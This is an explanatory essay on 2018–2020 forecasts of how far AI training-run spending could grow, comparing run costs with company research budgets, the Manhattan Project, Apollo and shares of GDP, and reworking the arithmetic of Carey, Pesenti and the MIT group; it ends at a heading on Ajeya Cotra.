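# Ceilings on AI training spending drawn from research budgets, Apollo and the Manhattan Project

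## What a training run costs and what it was compared with

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Chips process a large body of data and gradually adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers measure the amount of calculation, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

Through the 2010s the compute used in the largest training runs grew much faster than chips got cheaper, so the record run cost more each year. Between 2018 and 2022 several analysts tried to work out when this would have to stop. They based a ceiling on what anyone would spend on one run on budgets of known size. Some used a technology company's yearly research spending. Others used the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs; Apollo, which landed American astronauts on the Moon; or a share of gross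 domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Neither the cost of a run nor the budget it is compared with has a single agreed figure, and the cost of one run can vary by a factor of twenty depending on the definition.

### The price of one run

The largest figure given for the cost of a training run is usually the purchase price of the hardware, meaning the chips, servers and networking equipment. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated this at $800 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

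The hardware still exists when the run ends, though, and its owner can use it again. Amortised cost therefore charges the run only for the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more work per dollar. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year, which gives a simple approximation:

amortised cost ≈ value of a chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

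Chip-hours are the number of chips times the hours each one ran, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which a chip is losing value when the run starts. A chip that cost $10,000 and is a year old when training begins is worth about $7,200, and three months of training use up about $580 of that. GPT-4's amortised cost, including electricity, was $40 million, a twentieth of the purchase price.

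The cloud rental price is easier to calculate. It is the hourly rate a cloud company charges for a chip, multiplied by the chip-hours. Cottier and colleagues found that it gives figures about twice as high as the amortised method on average. They expected it to overstate the true cost, since most developers of the largest models own their chips or rent them under private agreements. The two methods give similar growth rates since 2016, 2.4 times a year by amortised cost and 2.5 times by rental price.

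Ryan Carey, who wrote the first of the spending forecasts, faced this problem in 2018 when he estimated the cost of AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had trained to play the board game Go. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018) cited a statement by DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, that the hardware had cost as much as $35 million, though other projects used it too. At Google's public rental rate, the final training run also came to $35 million. Carey guessed that Google's own costs were about a tenth of that rate, which brought the final run down to about $3 million.

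All of these figures cover only the final training run. Developers also run experiments and abandon and restart some attempts beforehand, and they test and adjust the model afterwards. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. That would raise GPT-4's $40 million to between $48 million and $160 million, excluding staff costs. For the four models they studied in detail, research staff made up 29% to 49% of the total amortised cost, counting employees' shares as pay.

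A company's capital expenditure covers much more than one training run. It includes the chips, buildings and power equipment that will serve many runs, as well as all the computing needed to answer users' requests, and accountants spread it over several years. A firm that spends $10 billion on data centres has not spent $10 billion on a model, and its capital budget can't be inferred from a forecast of what one run will cost.

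### The trend that started the debate

OpenAI's *AI and compute*, a post of 16 May 2018, reported that the compute in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law, the rule of thumb for computer chips, has a doubling time of two years and would have produced a sevenfold rise over the same period.

The comparison runs from AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made modern neural networks famous in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero. Under the heading *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the company explained how it made the estimates. Where a paper gave enough detail, the researchers counted operations directly by multiplying the operations per training example by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. Where it didn't, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run, and assumed that the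 chips did useful work about a third of the time. For AlexNet the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (A petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day, or roughly 10²⁰ operations.) Carey gives 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero, which is indeed a little over 300,000 times the AlexNet figure.

The arithmetic holds, but the sample was small. Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues (2022), who later assembled a larger dataset, note that the 3.4-month doubling time was based on 15 systems. OpenAI had chosen well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time, so the trend describes record runs, not ordinary research. Training the original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/20,000 of the compute used for AlphaGo Zero. When OpenAI later extended the series back to 1959, it found a doubling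 time of about two years before 2012. The fast trend was therefore only about five years old when forecasters began to extrapolate it, and it soon slowed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put the rise from 2012 to 2020 at 600,000-fold, only double the figure OpenAI had reported in 2018.

Better chips accounted for part of the growth in compute, but OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most of the record results used one to eight graphics processors from 2012 to 2014 and 10 to 100 from 2014 to 2016. After that, new methods of dividing up the work allowed far more. If compute grows tenfold in a year and most of the growth comes from buying or renting more chips, the cost grows nearly tenfold as well.

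OpenAI believed that the largest training runs of 2018 used hardware that had cost single-digit millions of dollars, with a much lower amortised cost. The world spent about $1 trillion a year on computing hardware. OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually stop the growth, but it considered absolute limits far away and thought it a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon. However, a rise from a few million dollars to $1 trillion takes only five or six tenfold steps, and spending was rising tenfold each year. On OpenAI's figures, a single run would have absorbed the world's annual hardware spending by about 2024, or somewhat later allowing for cheaper chips. Nobody expected that to happen, so the useful question was where below $1 trillion the growth would stop.

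### What the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost

A private company's research budget is the most natural limit on what it can spend on a training run. The laboratories that trained record models in 2018 did so as research, and one experiment can hardly cost more than the firm's entire research budget for the year. Carey put that budget at about $20 billion each for Amazon and Google.

For governments, analysts turned to public projects in which a state had spent a vast sum on a single technical goal. The cost of these projects in today's dollars depends on what is counted and which price index is used. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, converted NASA's own total for Apollo, $19.4 billion, to $98 billion in 2008 dollars. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* arrives at $25.8 billion because it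 adds ground facilities, salaries and overhead, and it uses a NASA price index for aerospace work to convert this to $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Expressing the cost as a share of GDP avoids the choice of a price index and shows how large it was relative to the economy.

Most of the figures below come from Stine's comparison for the Congressional Research Service, which prepares analyses for the US Congress. The exceptions are the Manhattan Project's peak year and its spending that year, discussed after the table, and the last row, which shows each total divided by GDP in the project's peak year ($230 billion in 1944, $815 billion in 1966).

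| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1942–1946 | fiscal years 1960–1973 |
| Total cost, dollars of the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Total cost, 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Peak year | 1944 | 1966 |
| Spending in the peak year, dollars of the time | $0.94 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Peak-year spending as a share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Peak-year spending as a share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% |
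| Total cost as a share of peak-year GDP | about 1% | about 2.4% |

Stine's notes give 1946 as the Manhattan Project's peak year, which looks like a slip. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives 1944, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts spending at $100 million a month by the middle of that year. *It's a Trap* (2015), a light-hearted paper on the finances of the Death Star in Star Wars, lists yearly spending of $939 million for 1944 and $281 million for 1946. Its five years add up to the same $2.2 billion that Stine reports. The 1946 figure would be 0.14% of GDP, so Stine's 0.4% fits only 1944.

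The table also shows where the common claim that the Manhattan Project took 1% of GDP comes from. *A civil super-Manhattan project in nuclear research* (2015), a proposal for a large programme of nuclear research, divides the project's $2 billion cost by the GDP of 1944 to get about 1%, and adds that the spending was spread over several years. Carey's source for the figure likewise divides a three-year cost by the GDP of 1945. The project never took more than about 0.4% of GDP in a single year. Dividing Apollo's total cost by one year's GDP gives 2.4%, so comparing 1% for the Manhattan Project with 0.4% for Apollo sets a whole project against one year of another.

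Similarly, many figures quoted for Apollo are for NASA as a whole. According to Stine, NASA received $4.5 billion in fiscal 1966, of which $3.0 billion went to Apollo. Carey divided the $4.5 billion by GDP and got roughly 0.5%. Other sources give NASA a larger budget. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, a chapter of NASA history, puts the agency's budget at $5.2 billion in 1965, or 5.3% of the federal budget. CBS News' *Apollo 11* gives NASA about 4.4% of the federal budget in 1966, twice Apollo's 2.2%, which implies close to $6 billion, or about 0.7% of GDP. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* uses 0.8%. For the cost of a single project, the right figure is Apollo's alone, 0.4% of GDP.

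Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, also converted the shares into today's money. The Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP comes to about $122 billion a year, and NASA's 0.8% to about $244 billion.

Neither Apollo nor the Manhattan Project stayed at its peak spending for long. The funding table in *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's history of the lunar spacecraft, shows Apollo's funding rising from $100,000 for studies in 1960 to $160 million in 1962, $617 million in 1963 and $3.0 billion in 1966, then declining. Each programme's peak share of GDP therefore measures what the United States paid for a year or two, under the pressure of war or rivalry with the Soviet Union.

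The money also went mostly on things other than research. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, found that 73% of the spending to the end of 1945 was for plant, meaning roughly construction and other one-off purchases. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, received 4%, and the factories that produced uranium and plutonium received most of the rest. The project's $2.2 billion is therefore more like the purchase price of a training cluster than the amortised cost of a run. Comparing that total with a $40 million amortised run suggests far more room for growth than comparing it with the $800 million that the machines cost.

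### Turning a ceiling into a date

Given a ceiling, a present cost and a rate of growth, the date follows from one line of arithmetic, which Carey used in 2018:

years until the ceiling = years per tenfold rise in cost × log₁₀(ceiling ÷ present cost)

The logarithm is the number of tenfold increases between the cost of today's largest run and the ceiling. There are three between $10 million and $10 billion, since the ratio is 1,000.

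The time it takes for the cost of a training run to rise tenfold depends on how fast compute grows and how fast its price falls. If both rates are measured in tenfold steps per year, the growth rate of cost is the first minus the second. Suppose that compute rises tenfold every year while its price falls tenfold every ten years. Cost then rises by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 steps a year, and each step takes 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1 years. The $10 million run reaches $10 billion, three steps up, in about 3.3 years.

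The date when spending reaches the ceiling depends on the ceiling's logarithm, so errors in the ceiling move the date only slightly. Raising the ceiling from $10 billion to $100 billion delays the date by only 1.1 years. Using $35 million instead of $3 million for AlphaGo Zero shifts the starting point by about the same amount. At this growth rate, the confusion over whether the Manhattan Project figure is 0.4% or 1% of GDP changes the date by about five months.

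The growth rate matters much more, because the whole answer scales with it. At the 2.4-fold yearly rise that Cottier and colleagues measured, costs take about 2.6 years to grow tenfold, and nearly eight years to grow from the same $10 million to $10 billion.

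## Ryan Carey, 2018: research budgets and 1% of GDP as upper bounds

Ryan Carey published his forecast on 10 July 2018, eight weeks after OpenAI's post. It was a guest post for AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence about how AI is likely to develop. Carey estimated that the growth in compute OpenAI had measured would remain affordable for between 3.5 and 10 years. He used "experiment" to mean both the final training run of a record system and the trial runs before it.

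### From growth rates to dates

Compute in the largest experiments was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing tenfold about every 0.97 years. Carey used AI Impacts data for the price of compute, which had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the previous quarter-century but had more recently been falling tenfold only every 12 years. Combining these trends, he concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The 1.4-year figure assumes the faster fall in prices.

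Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero, the largest experiment at the time, cost about $10 million. He got $10–30 million from the price of DeepMind's hardware and $3–10 million from Google's rental rate, and the two ranges meet at $10 million.

Carey estimated the most a company would pay at $20 billion, a rounded figure based on the yearly research and development budgets of the two biggest spenders, Amazon ($22.6 billion) and Google ($16.6 billion). He used 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, for the US government, which he thought was probably the richest actor.

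The company ceiling is 2,000 times the starting cost, or 3.3 tenfold steps, and the government ceiling is 20,000 times, or 4.3 steps. At 1.1 to 1.4 years a step (1.129 and 1.391 before rounding), spending would take 3.7 to 4.6 years to reach the company ceiling and 4.9 to 6.0 years to reach the government ceiling. Counted from the date of the post, companies would have reached their ceiling between April 2022 and February 2023, and the government between May 2023 and July 2024. Counted from October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, every date is nine months earlier.

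Carey made a small error in a footnote to the derivation. He subtracted the yearly fall in price from 0.97, which is the number of years compute takes to rise tenfold. He should have subtracted it from the yearly growth rate, which is 1 ÷ 0.97, or 1.03 tenfold steps a year. The error has little effect because 0.97 is so close to 1. With the correction, cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, and spending reaches both ceilings a few months sooner.

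The table gives the dates for Carey's two ceilings and three others, calculated both with his arithmetic and with the correction. All the calculations start from $10 million in July 2018.

| Ceiling | Years (Carey's arithmetic) | Date | Years (corrected) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion, a tenth of a company's research budget | 2.6–3.2 | Feb 2021 – Sep 2021 | 2.4–2.9 | Dec 2020 – Jun 2021 |
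| $20 billion, Carey's limit for companies | 3.7–4.6 | Apr 2022 – Feb 2023 | 3.5–4.2 | Jan 2022 – Sep 2022 |
| $80 billion, 0.4% of GDP | 4.4–5.4 | Dec 2022 – Dec 2023 | 4.1–5.0 | Aug 2022 – Jul 2023 |
| $200 billion, Carey's limit for the government | 4.9–6.0 | May 2023 – Jul 2024 | 4.5–5.5 | Jan 2023 – Jan 2024 |
| $2 trillion, 10% of GDP | 6.0–7.4 | Jul 2024 – Nov 2025 | 5.6–6.8 | Feb 2024 – Apr 2025 |

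### What a higher ceiling buys

Each tenfold increase in the spending ceiling extends the trend by only 1.1 to 1.4 years. A government willing to spend 10% of GDP, ten times what Carey assumed, would have kept up with the trend until 2024 or 2025. A company willing to spend only a tenth of its research budget on one experiment would have fallen behind in 2021. Carey's conclusion that the trend had only a few years left would therefore still hold if his ceilings were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

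The government's date also depends on chip prices, which Carey is uncertain about. It changes by 1.1 years depending on whether the price of compute falls tenfold in 4 years or in 12, the same as if the ceiling changed roughly tenfold.

Ceilings of $20 billion and $200 billion produce nearly the same date, so the argument is robust as a claim about how long the trend could last but much less useful as a claim about how much anyone would spend. That robustness also depends on costs growing so fast. At the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Cottier and colleagues later measured, a $10 million experiment would not have reached $20 billion until early 2027.

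### Testing the two ceilings

The 1% of GDP figure is the less well sourced of the two. Carey described it as the Manhattan Project's peak spending, but in his source, a 2017 report by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan for Harvard's Belfer Center, it was the project's total cost over three years. Peak spending was about 0.4% of GDP. At 0.4%, the government ceiling would have been $80 billion, and spending would have reached it about half a year earlier.

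One can defend the 1% as the cost of a whole project if a record experiment is seen as the end point of several years' work. In that case Apollo, at 2.4% of one year's GDP, is the larger precedent, and the ceiling should be closer to $480 billion. Using $480 billion instead of $80 billion moves the date by only about a year.

Carey's footnote also mentions a larger precedent that he didn't use. He estimated that the United States spent about 4.5% of GDP on nuclear weapons for several years after the war, which he called "a little higher" than the Manhattan Project's 1%. He seems to have multiplied nuclear weapons' average share of defence spending from 1947 to 1952 (30%) by defence's share of GDP in 1952 (15%). The country was fighting in Korea in 1952, so the result is probably too high for the earlier years. Even a 4.5% ceiling, or $900 billion, would add less than a year to the government's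 date.

The $20 billion limit for companies has accurate sources (Carey checked Google's figure against its annual report), but it is generous. Reaching it would mean spending a whole year's research budget at Amazon or Google on one experiment, with nothing left for other projects or the salaries of the people running it, and no research director would agree to that.

In another sense the research-budget limit was too strict, for a reason OpenAI had already given in May 2018. Most neural network computing at the time went to inference, the running of finished models for users, so companies could switch some of those chips to training, or afford much larger fleets than research alone would justify. OpenAI thought that with enough economic incentive this could keep the trend going for several more years. A firm that buys chips to serve its customers pays for them out of its capital budget,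 so its research budget is a poor guide to how many it can buy. Quartz (2026) reported testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, up from about $30 million in 2017, though that covers all of its computing, not a single training run.

The starting cost is also uncertain, but it matters less. Carey's dates would be seven to nine months later if it were $3 million instead of $10 million, and earlier by about as much if it were $30 million.

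### Carey's qualifications

Carey presented his figures as upper bounds. The 2012–2018 trend in compute growth might stop sooner, suddenly or gradually, for instance if AI research proved less economically useful than people expected. So the forecast could fail only if compute kept growing at that rate for longer than he allowed.

He discussed two ways in which that might happen. The first was specialised hardware. If new chips made compute 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the ordinary fall in price, the trend could last another 3 to 4 years. This has the same effect as raising the ceiling a thousandfold, which adds three tenfold steps of a little over a year each. The 10 years at the top of his overall range is the sum of 6.0 years for the government at the slower growth in cost and 4.2 years for cheaper chips.

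The second was a change in the economy. For the trend to last much more than a decade, Carey thought, economic output would have to grow tenfold or more every year. (On the corrected rates, the cost of an experiment rises six- to ninefold a year, so slightly slower growth would be enough.) He considered such growth an extreme scenario, and the only plausible cause he could see was some extremely powerful AI technology, whose gains would also justify the continuing investment.

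### What the money would buy before it ran out

Carey cared about the date because the trend might first reach the compute needed to simulate a human brain. The median estimate in AI Impacts' collection was 10¹⁸ operations a second. Running a simulation at that rate for eighteen years, the length of a childhood, would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero had used 1,860, and the trend would grow from that to 7 million in about 3.4 years.

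Simulating a brain through childhood might not be enough, since AI systems needed far more practice than people did. AlphaGo Zero had played about 2.5 million games before it became superhuman, which is roughly 300 years of play at an hour a game. The trend would take another 14 months, or 4.6 years in all, to reach the compute needed to simulate a brain for that long. On the corrected figures, companies could no longer pay by then but the government might just have been able to, so in this case, unusually, the choice of ceiling affects the answer.

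Estimates of the brain's computing power run from 3×10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations a second, a range too wide for any of this to settle much. At the low end, AlphaGo Zero had already used more compute than simulating a childhood would need. At the high end, no experiment would reach that amount before spending hit its limit. Simulating the whole evolution of the brain was out of reach on any of Carey's assumptions. He guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities, would be easier to build than such a simulation and could come before or after the 300-year mark.

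### Brockman's five more years

On 26 June 2018, two weeks before Carey's post, Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified to two subcommittees of the House of Representatives. According to the House Science Committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he said that compute in the largest training runs had been doubling every three and a half months and that OpenAI expected this to continue for five more years. He said this would require only proven hardware, with no breakthroughs in quantum or optical computing.

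He compared the growth since 2012 to a phone battery that used to last a day and now lasted 800 years, and said that in five more years it would last 100 million years. The arithmetic is right. A 300,000-fold increase turns one day into about 820 years, and five years of doubling every 3.5 months multiplies that by another 145,000. His comparison therefore assumes that growth continues at the full rate.

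Brockman was more careful in his written statement for the same hearing, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* (2018). He expected the trend to continue but didn't say for how long, and he applied the five-year period to a weaker claim, that existing methods allowed "substantial increases in compute each year". As evidence he cited progress in using many computers at once and more than 45 startups that OpenAI was tracking, most of which were designing AI chips based on proven technology.

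He put no price on the runs in his opening statement or written testimony, but Carey's method gives an estimate. A run with 145,000 times AlphaGo Zero's compute would cost about $1.4 trillion at 2018 prices. Five years of falling chip prices would reduce that to between $80 billion and $550 billion, or 0.4% to 2.8% of GDP. Even the low end is four times the research budget of Amazon or Google. For a company to pay for the run out of $20 billion, the new chips would have had to make compute 4 to 28 times cheaper than the existing trend would. The disagreement was therefore largely about how good those 45 startups were and how much a company would pay.

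In a footnote, Carey called Brockman's forecast "a bold prediction according to my models". By those models, private organisations would already have fallen behind the trend after five years, and the government could keep up for at most one more year. With the slip corrected, that limit falls to about half a year.

Brockman was more cautious when Representative Daniel Lipinski asked why he expected AGI so much sooner than the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. He told the House Science Committee that he was not predicting AGI would come soon, only that nobody could rule it out, and that while the growth in hardware lasted, "we're in a fog and it's hard to make confident projections". He also said that OpenAI's recent work on the video game Dota 2 had needed a cluster of around 10,000 machines, and that it wasn't clear how a university could get access to anything similar.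 Costs were already excluding some researchers, well before they became a problem for Google.

The trend ended much sooner than Brockman or Carey's upper bounds allowed. A later post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added recent large experiments to OpenAI's chart and found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when the old rate would have produced about ten. By June 2023, when Brockman's five years were up, the newest landmark model was GPT-4, with an amortised cost of about $40 million. This was consistent with Carey's forecast, which only set a maximum on how long the trend could last. But the trend ended when experiments still cost far less than $20 billion, so it provides no evidence about whether $20 billion was the right limit.

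### Garfinkel's pessimistic reading

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied to OpenAI on the same site in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2018). He accepted Carey's argument that the trend would reach financial and physical limits within the decade, and used it to argue against the common view that OpenAI's data made powerful AI more likely to come soon.

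Carey argued that if compute is one of the main drivers of progress, as OpenAI believed, and people had underestimated how fast it was growing, then each unit of compute had produced less progress than they thought. They had also been wrong to expect the growth to last. Without some major change, progress should therefore slow fairly soon, and the systems that exist when it does should be disappointing.

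Garfinkel regarded this as the default reading, because people usually treat fast-growing inputs as bad news in other sciences. Drug companies have spent exponentially more on research while the rate of new drugs has stayed about level, which worries them. Economists have found similar patterns in agriculture and chip manufacturing. He argued that anyone who wanted to treat AI differently needed to give a clear reason.

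Garfinkel's sketch of such a reason was close to the second half of Carey's post. One would have to estimate the compute needed to match a human brain, show that the trend would supply it before hitting the limit, and argue that this much compute would be nearly enough to build systems that can do much of what people do. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all three parts convincing at once. Even if someone could, OpenAI's data would only bring the threshold forward, perhaps from ten years away to five.

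The first step of his argument seems to me more doubtful than the second. It assumes that people had judged the abilities of existing systems about right, so that learning how much compute went into them could only lower the estimate of what a given amount of compute can achieve. If people had underrated the systems, that estimate would need less revision. The second step depends only on Carey's arithmetic, which holds whether the ceiling is $20 billion or ten times as much.

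## Jerome Pesenti, 2019: an experiment "nobody can afford"

Carey took an entire research budget, $20 billion, as the most a company would pay for one experiment. A year later Jerome Pesenti, the vice president in charge of AI at Facebook (now Meta), which trained large models, gave a limit at least 200 times lower. Researchers at MIT soon reached a similar conclusion from the error rates of image-recognition programs.

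### From seven figures to nine

At a July 2019 conference run by the technology news site VentureBeat, Pesenti said that the demand for compute was keeping him up at night, because companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most they could afford for one experiment (VentureBeat, 2019). He cited OpenAI's figure of tenfold growth a year since 2012. He expected compute to keep growing and bringing gains, but more slowly, since nobody could keep up with a tenfold rise every year.

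In December 2019, Pesenti told Wired that the cost of the top experiments was going up tenfold each year, according to Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down*. He said an experiment might cost seven figures at the time, but would never reach nine or ten: "it's not possible, nobody can afford that". Cost was one of several limitations he raised. Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP* reports that he also told Wired AI was still very far from human intelligence.

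A seven-figure experiment costs between $1 million and $10 million, and nine figures start at $100 million. Pesenti left eight figures open, so his ceiling was somewhere between $10 million and $100 million. If costs grew tenfold a year, a $1 million experiment in December 2019 would become a $100 million one by December 2021, and a $10 million experiment would reach $100 million a year sooner. He was therefore predicting that the trend would break within two years at most, and his July remark suggests he thought it was already breaking.

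However, tenfold a year was OpenAI's rate for growth in compute, and chips were getting cheaper. With the faster of Carey's two price trends, cost would have risen about sixfold a year. The compute trend had also stalled after 2018, so the tenfold rate was already out of date. The table shows when an experiment would reach nine figures if cost grew tenfold a year, sixfold a year, or at the 2.4-fold rate that Cottier and colleagues later measured.

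| Yearly growth in cost | Starting from $1 million | Starting from $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold (Pesenti) | Dec 2021 | Dec 2020 |
| 6-fold (allowing for cheaper chips) | mid-2022 | early 2021 |
| 2.4-fold (measured later) | early 2025 | mid-2022 |

Pesenti claimed that tenfold growth would stop and that nobody would pay nine figures for an experiment. He was right about the first, but the second doesn't follow from it, because slower growth only delays the nine-figure experiment by a few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model, including data and staff, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

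### What "afford" meant at Facebook

A $100 million experiment would have cost about 0.5% of the yearly research budgets that Carey found for Amazon and Google. Companies of that size could pay for it, so Pesenti seems to have used "afford" to mean what the head of a laboratory could justify.

Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, told Fortune (2020) that the company had long avoided research with no direct link to a product, and that founding its AI research laboratory in 2013 was a big change. Pesenti ran that laboratory, along with teams that built AI tools and helped put AI into Facebook's products.

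In Matt Turck's interview *Facebook as an AI company*, from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Pesenti said Facebook used AI to rank posts, choose advertisements and detect content that broke its rules. It didn't sell AI and had no plans to. Its largest machine-learning cost was inference, because every new post set off hundreds of algorithms at once.

A large experimental model earned nothing in this arrangement unless it later led to better ranking or moderation, and it competed with other research and with systems that brought in money. After he left the company, Pesenti said in *Jerome Pesenti*, an interview on the Gradient Dissent podcast, that advertising and recommendation systems had justified his whole team's budget several times over. A record training run could not be justified that way. A company that sold access to its models could have counted those sales against the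 cost.

Turck also asked about cost as a barrier to progress, and Pesenti brought up his remark to Wired that the field would "hit the wall". He said he had only been stating the obvious, since no exponential growth lasts forever. His team was still looking for the next advance from scale, and had recently released BlenderBot, a chatbot with 9 billion parameters. But he also called single runs costing millions unsustainable, even for Facebook. Taken literally, this puts the ceiling below what companies were already paying. His remark about exponentials applies to any exponential growth and implies no particular ceiling. Only his remark to Wired is a forecast that later spending can test.

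### What each improvement costs

In 2018 Brockman had already wondered how universities could get access to enough compute. Partly to help universities, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues proposed in *Green AI* (2019) that researchers publish a "price tag" for each model and that the field judge efficiency alongside accuracy.

Neil Thompson, Kristjan Greenewald, Keeheon Lee and Gabriel Manso went further and tried to calculate how much compute future progress would need. They presented this work in a 2020 paper, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, and then for a wider audience in a 2021 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, "Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns".

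According to a short version by Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, the compute that neural networks used grew for decades about as fast as computers improved, some 50,000-fold, so the cost of running one stayed roughly level. After 2012, compute use grew far faster. Graphics processors and other specialised chips gave a total gain of only about 35-fold, and much of the rest of the growth came from running more machines for longer.

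They then asked why deep learning needs so much compute. Its models often have more parameters than training examples; one leading image recogniser of 2020 had 480 million parameters for 1.2 million images. Training compute grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of examples, so if the model has to grow in step with its data, compute grows with the square of the data. If the error rate falls with the square root of the data, as simple statistical theory suggests, halving the error takes four times the data and sixteen times the compute. Compute then rises with the fourth power of performance (one divided by the error rate), which Thompson and colleagues thought might be the theoretical minimum.

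Actual progress had required far more compute. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they found that compute had risen with about the ninth power of performance. For other tasks, such as translation and question answering, the exponents ranged from 7.7 to 50.

The best ImageNet model at the time got 11.5% of images wrong, and the paper estimates that training it cost about $1 million, a seven-figure sum like the one Pesenti had mentioned. Thompson and colleagues projected the cost of reaching a 5% error rate by extending the past trend in two ways that fitted the data about equally well. In the polynomial version, compute rises with a fixed power of performance, and reaching 5% takes 100,000 times more compute, costs about $100 billion on the hardware of the time, and emits about 10 billion pounds of carbon dioxide. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), a survey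 of ways to reduce training costs, cites the 2021 projection as a 5% error rate by 2025, with emissions equal to a month of New York City's.

In the exponential version, compute multiplies by about 14 each time performance rises by one, and performance has to rise from 8.7 to 20. The cost comes to $10¹⁹, more than 100,000 times what the world produces in a year.

### The exponent

In the polynomial version the result depends almost entirely on one number, the exponent *k*:

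compute needed = present compute × (11.5 ÷ 5)^*k* = present compute × 2.3^*k*

The table applies the formula to different exponents, starting from the $1 million model and keeping hardware prices fixed.

| Exponent | Rise in compute | Cost at a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (possible theoretical minimum) | 28-fold | $28 million |
| 9 (reported for image recognition) | 1,800-fold | $1.8 billion |
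| about 14 (implied by the published projection) | 100,000-fold | $100 billion |

The projection of $100 billion implies a steeper exponent than the 9 that the short version reports. With an exponent of 9, the model would cost about a tenth of Carey's ceiling for companies, and with 4 its cost might even fall within Pesenti's. The conclusion that progress would soon become unaffordable assumes that researchers will go on paying the past price for each improvement. A method that lowers the exponent would change the projected cost by a factor of thousands, but five years of falling hardware prices, at Carey's two rates, would reduce $100 billion only to between $6 billion and $38 billion.

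The same method also gives very different answers for different tasks. Even in the polynomial version, cutting the error on a question-answering test from 4.6% to 2% would cost only about $10 million, while cutting it on English–French translation from 54% to 30% would cost $10¹⁵. It's hard to derive a general limit on spending from these figures, because each is the price of a particular test score, which may have little to do with what a model is worth to whoever pays for it.

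Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to pay such sums, which they called prohibitive without naming a maximum. They used the projections to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become for deep learning to reach the benchmarks.

A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, in the discussion under *[Preprint] The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), attacked the first version of the paper for ignoring earlier research on scaling. The commenter later conceded that the July 2022 version acknowledged this research and tried to defend its different approach, but remained unimpressed. The objection matters for the exponent because comparing models that different groups built in different years mixes the effect of compute with changes in design and data. Scaling research typically isolates the effect of compute by training one kind of model at many sizes.

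### Efficiency or stagnation

Pesenti and the MIT group both expected compute to grow more slowly and researchers to turn to efficient methods. Pesenti thought the change was manageable. He told Turck that researchers should weigh accuracy against efficiency and that specialised chips would help, while his team went on scaling at less than tenfold a year. VentureBeat's report of his talk mentions Pluribus, a poker program by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University that could take on world-class players after training on $150 worth of cloud computing.

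Thompson and colleagues took a starker view, that performance would stagnate unless researchers found ways to improve it without more compute. They reviewed the known remedies and found none close to sufficient. Recent work on compressing networks had cut compute by a factor of two in one case and eight in another, but much of this research reduced the compute needed to use a model rather than to train it. Automated searches for smaller designs had to train many models along the way. Specialised chips faced diminishing returns. Thompson and colleagues therefore looked to a fundamental redesign of deep learning, or to other kinds of machine learning that build in expert knowledge, for example of physics. In 2024 Manso was still presenting the limits of deep learning, with ImageNet as his first example (Computing Community Consortium, 2024).

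Thompson and colleagues thought each improvement would become too expensive. Pesenti saw that larger models kept getting better, which he told Turck had surprised him and many other experts. His limit was therefore what a company was willing to pay, which can change quickly if the results are good enough. Efficient methods don't necessarily hold spending down, because they also increase what a large run can achieve. Shortly before Pesenti left Meta, the company switched on one of the largest AI computing clusters in the world. He told Gradient Dissent that it was "staggeringly expensive" and that, although efficiency could still improve, he couldn't see how to avoid such costs when scale worked so well.

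## Ajeya Cotra, 2020: spending that levels off at 1% of GDP

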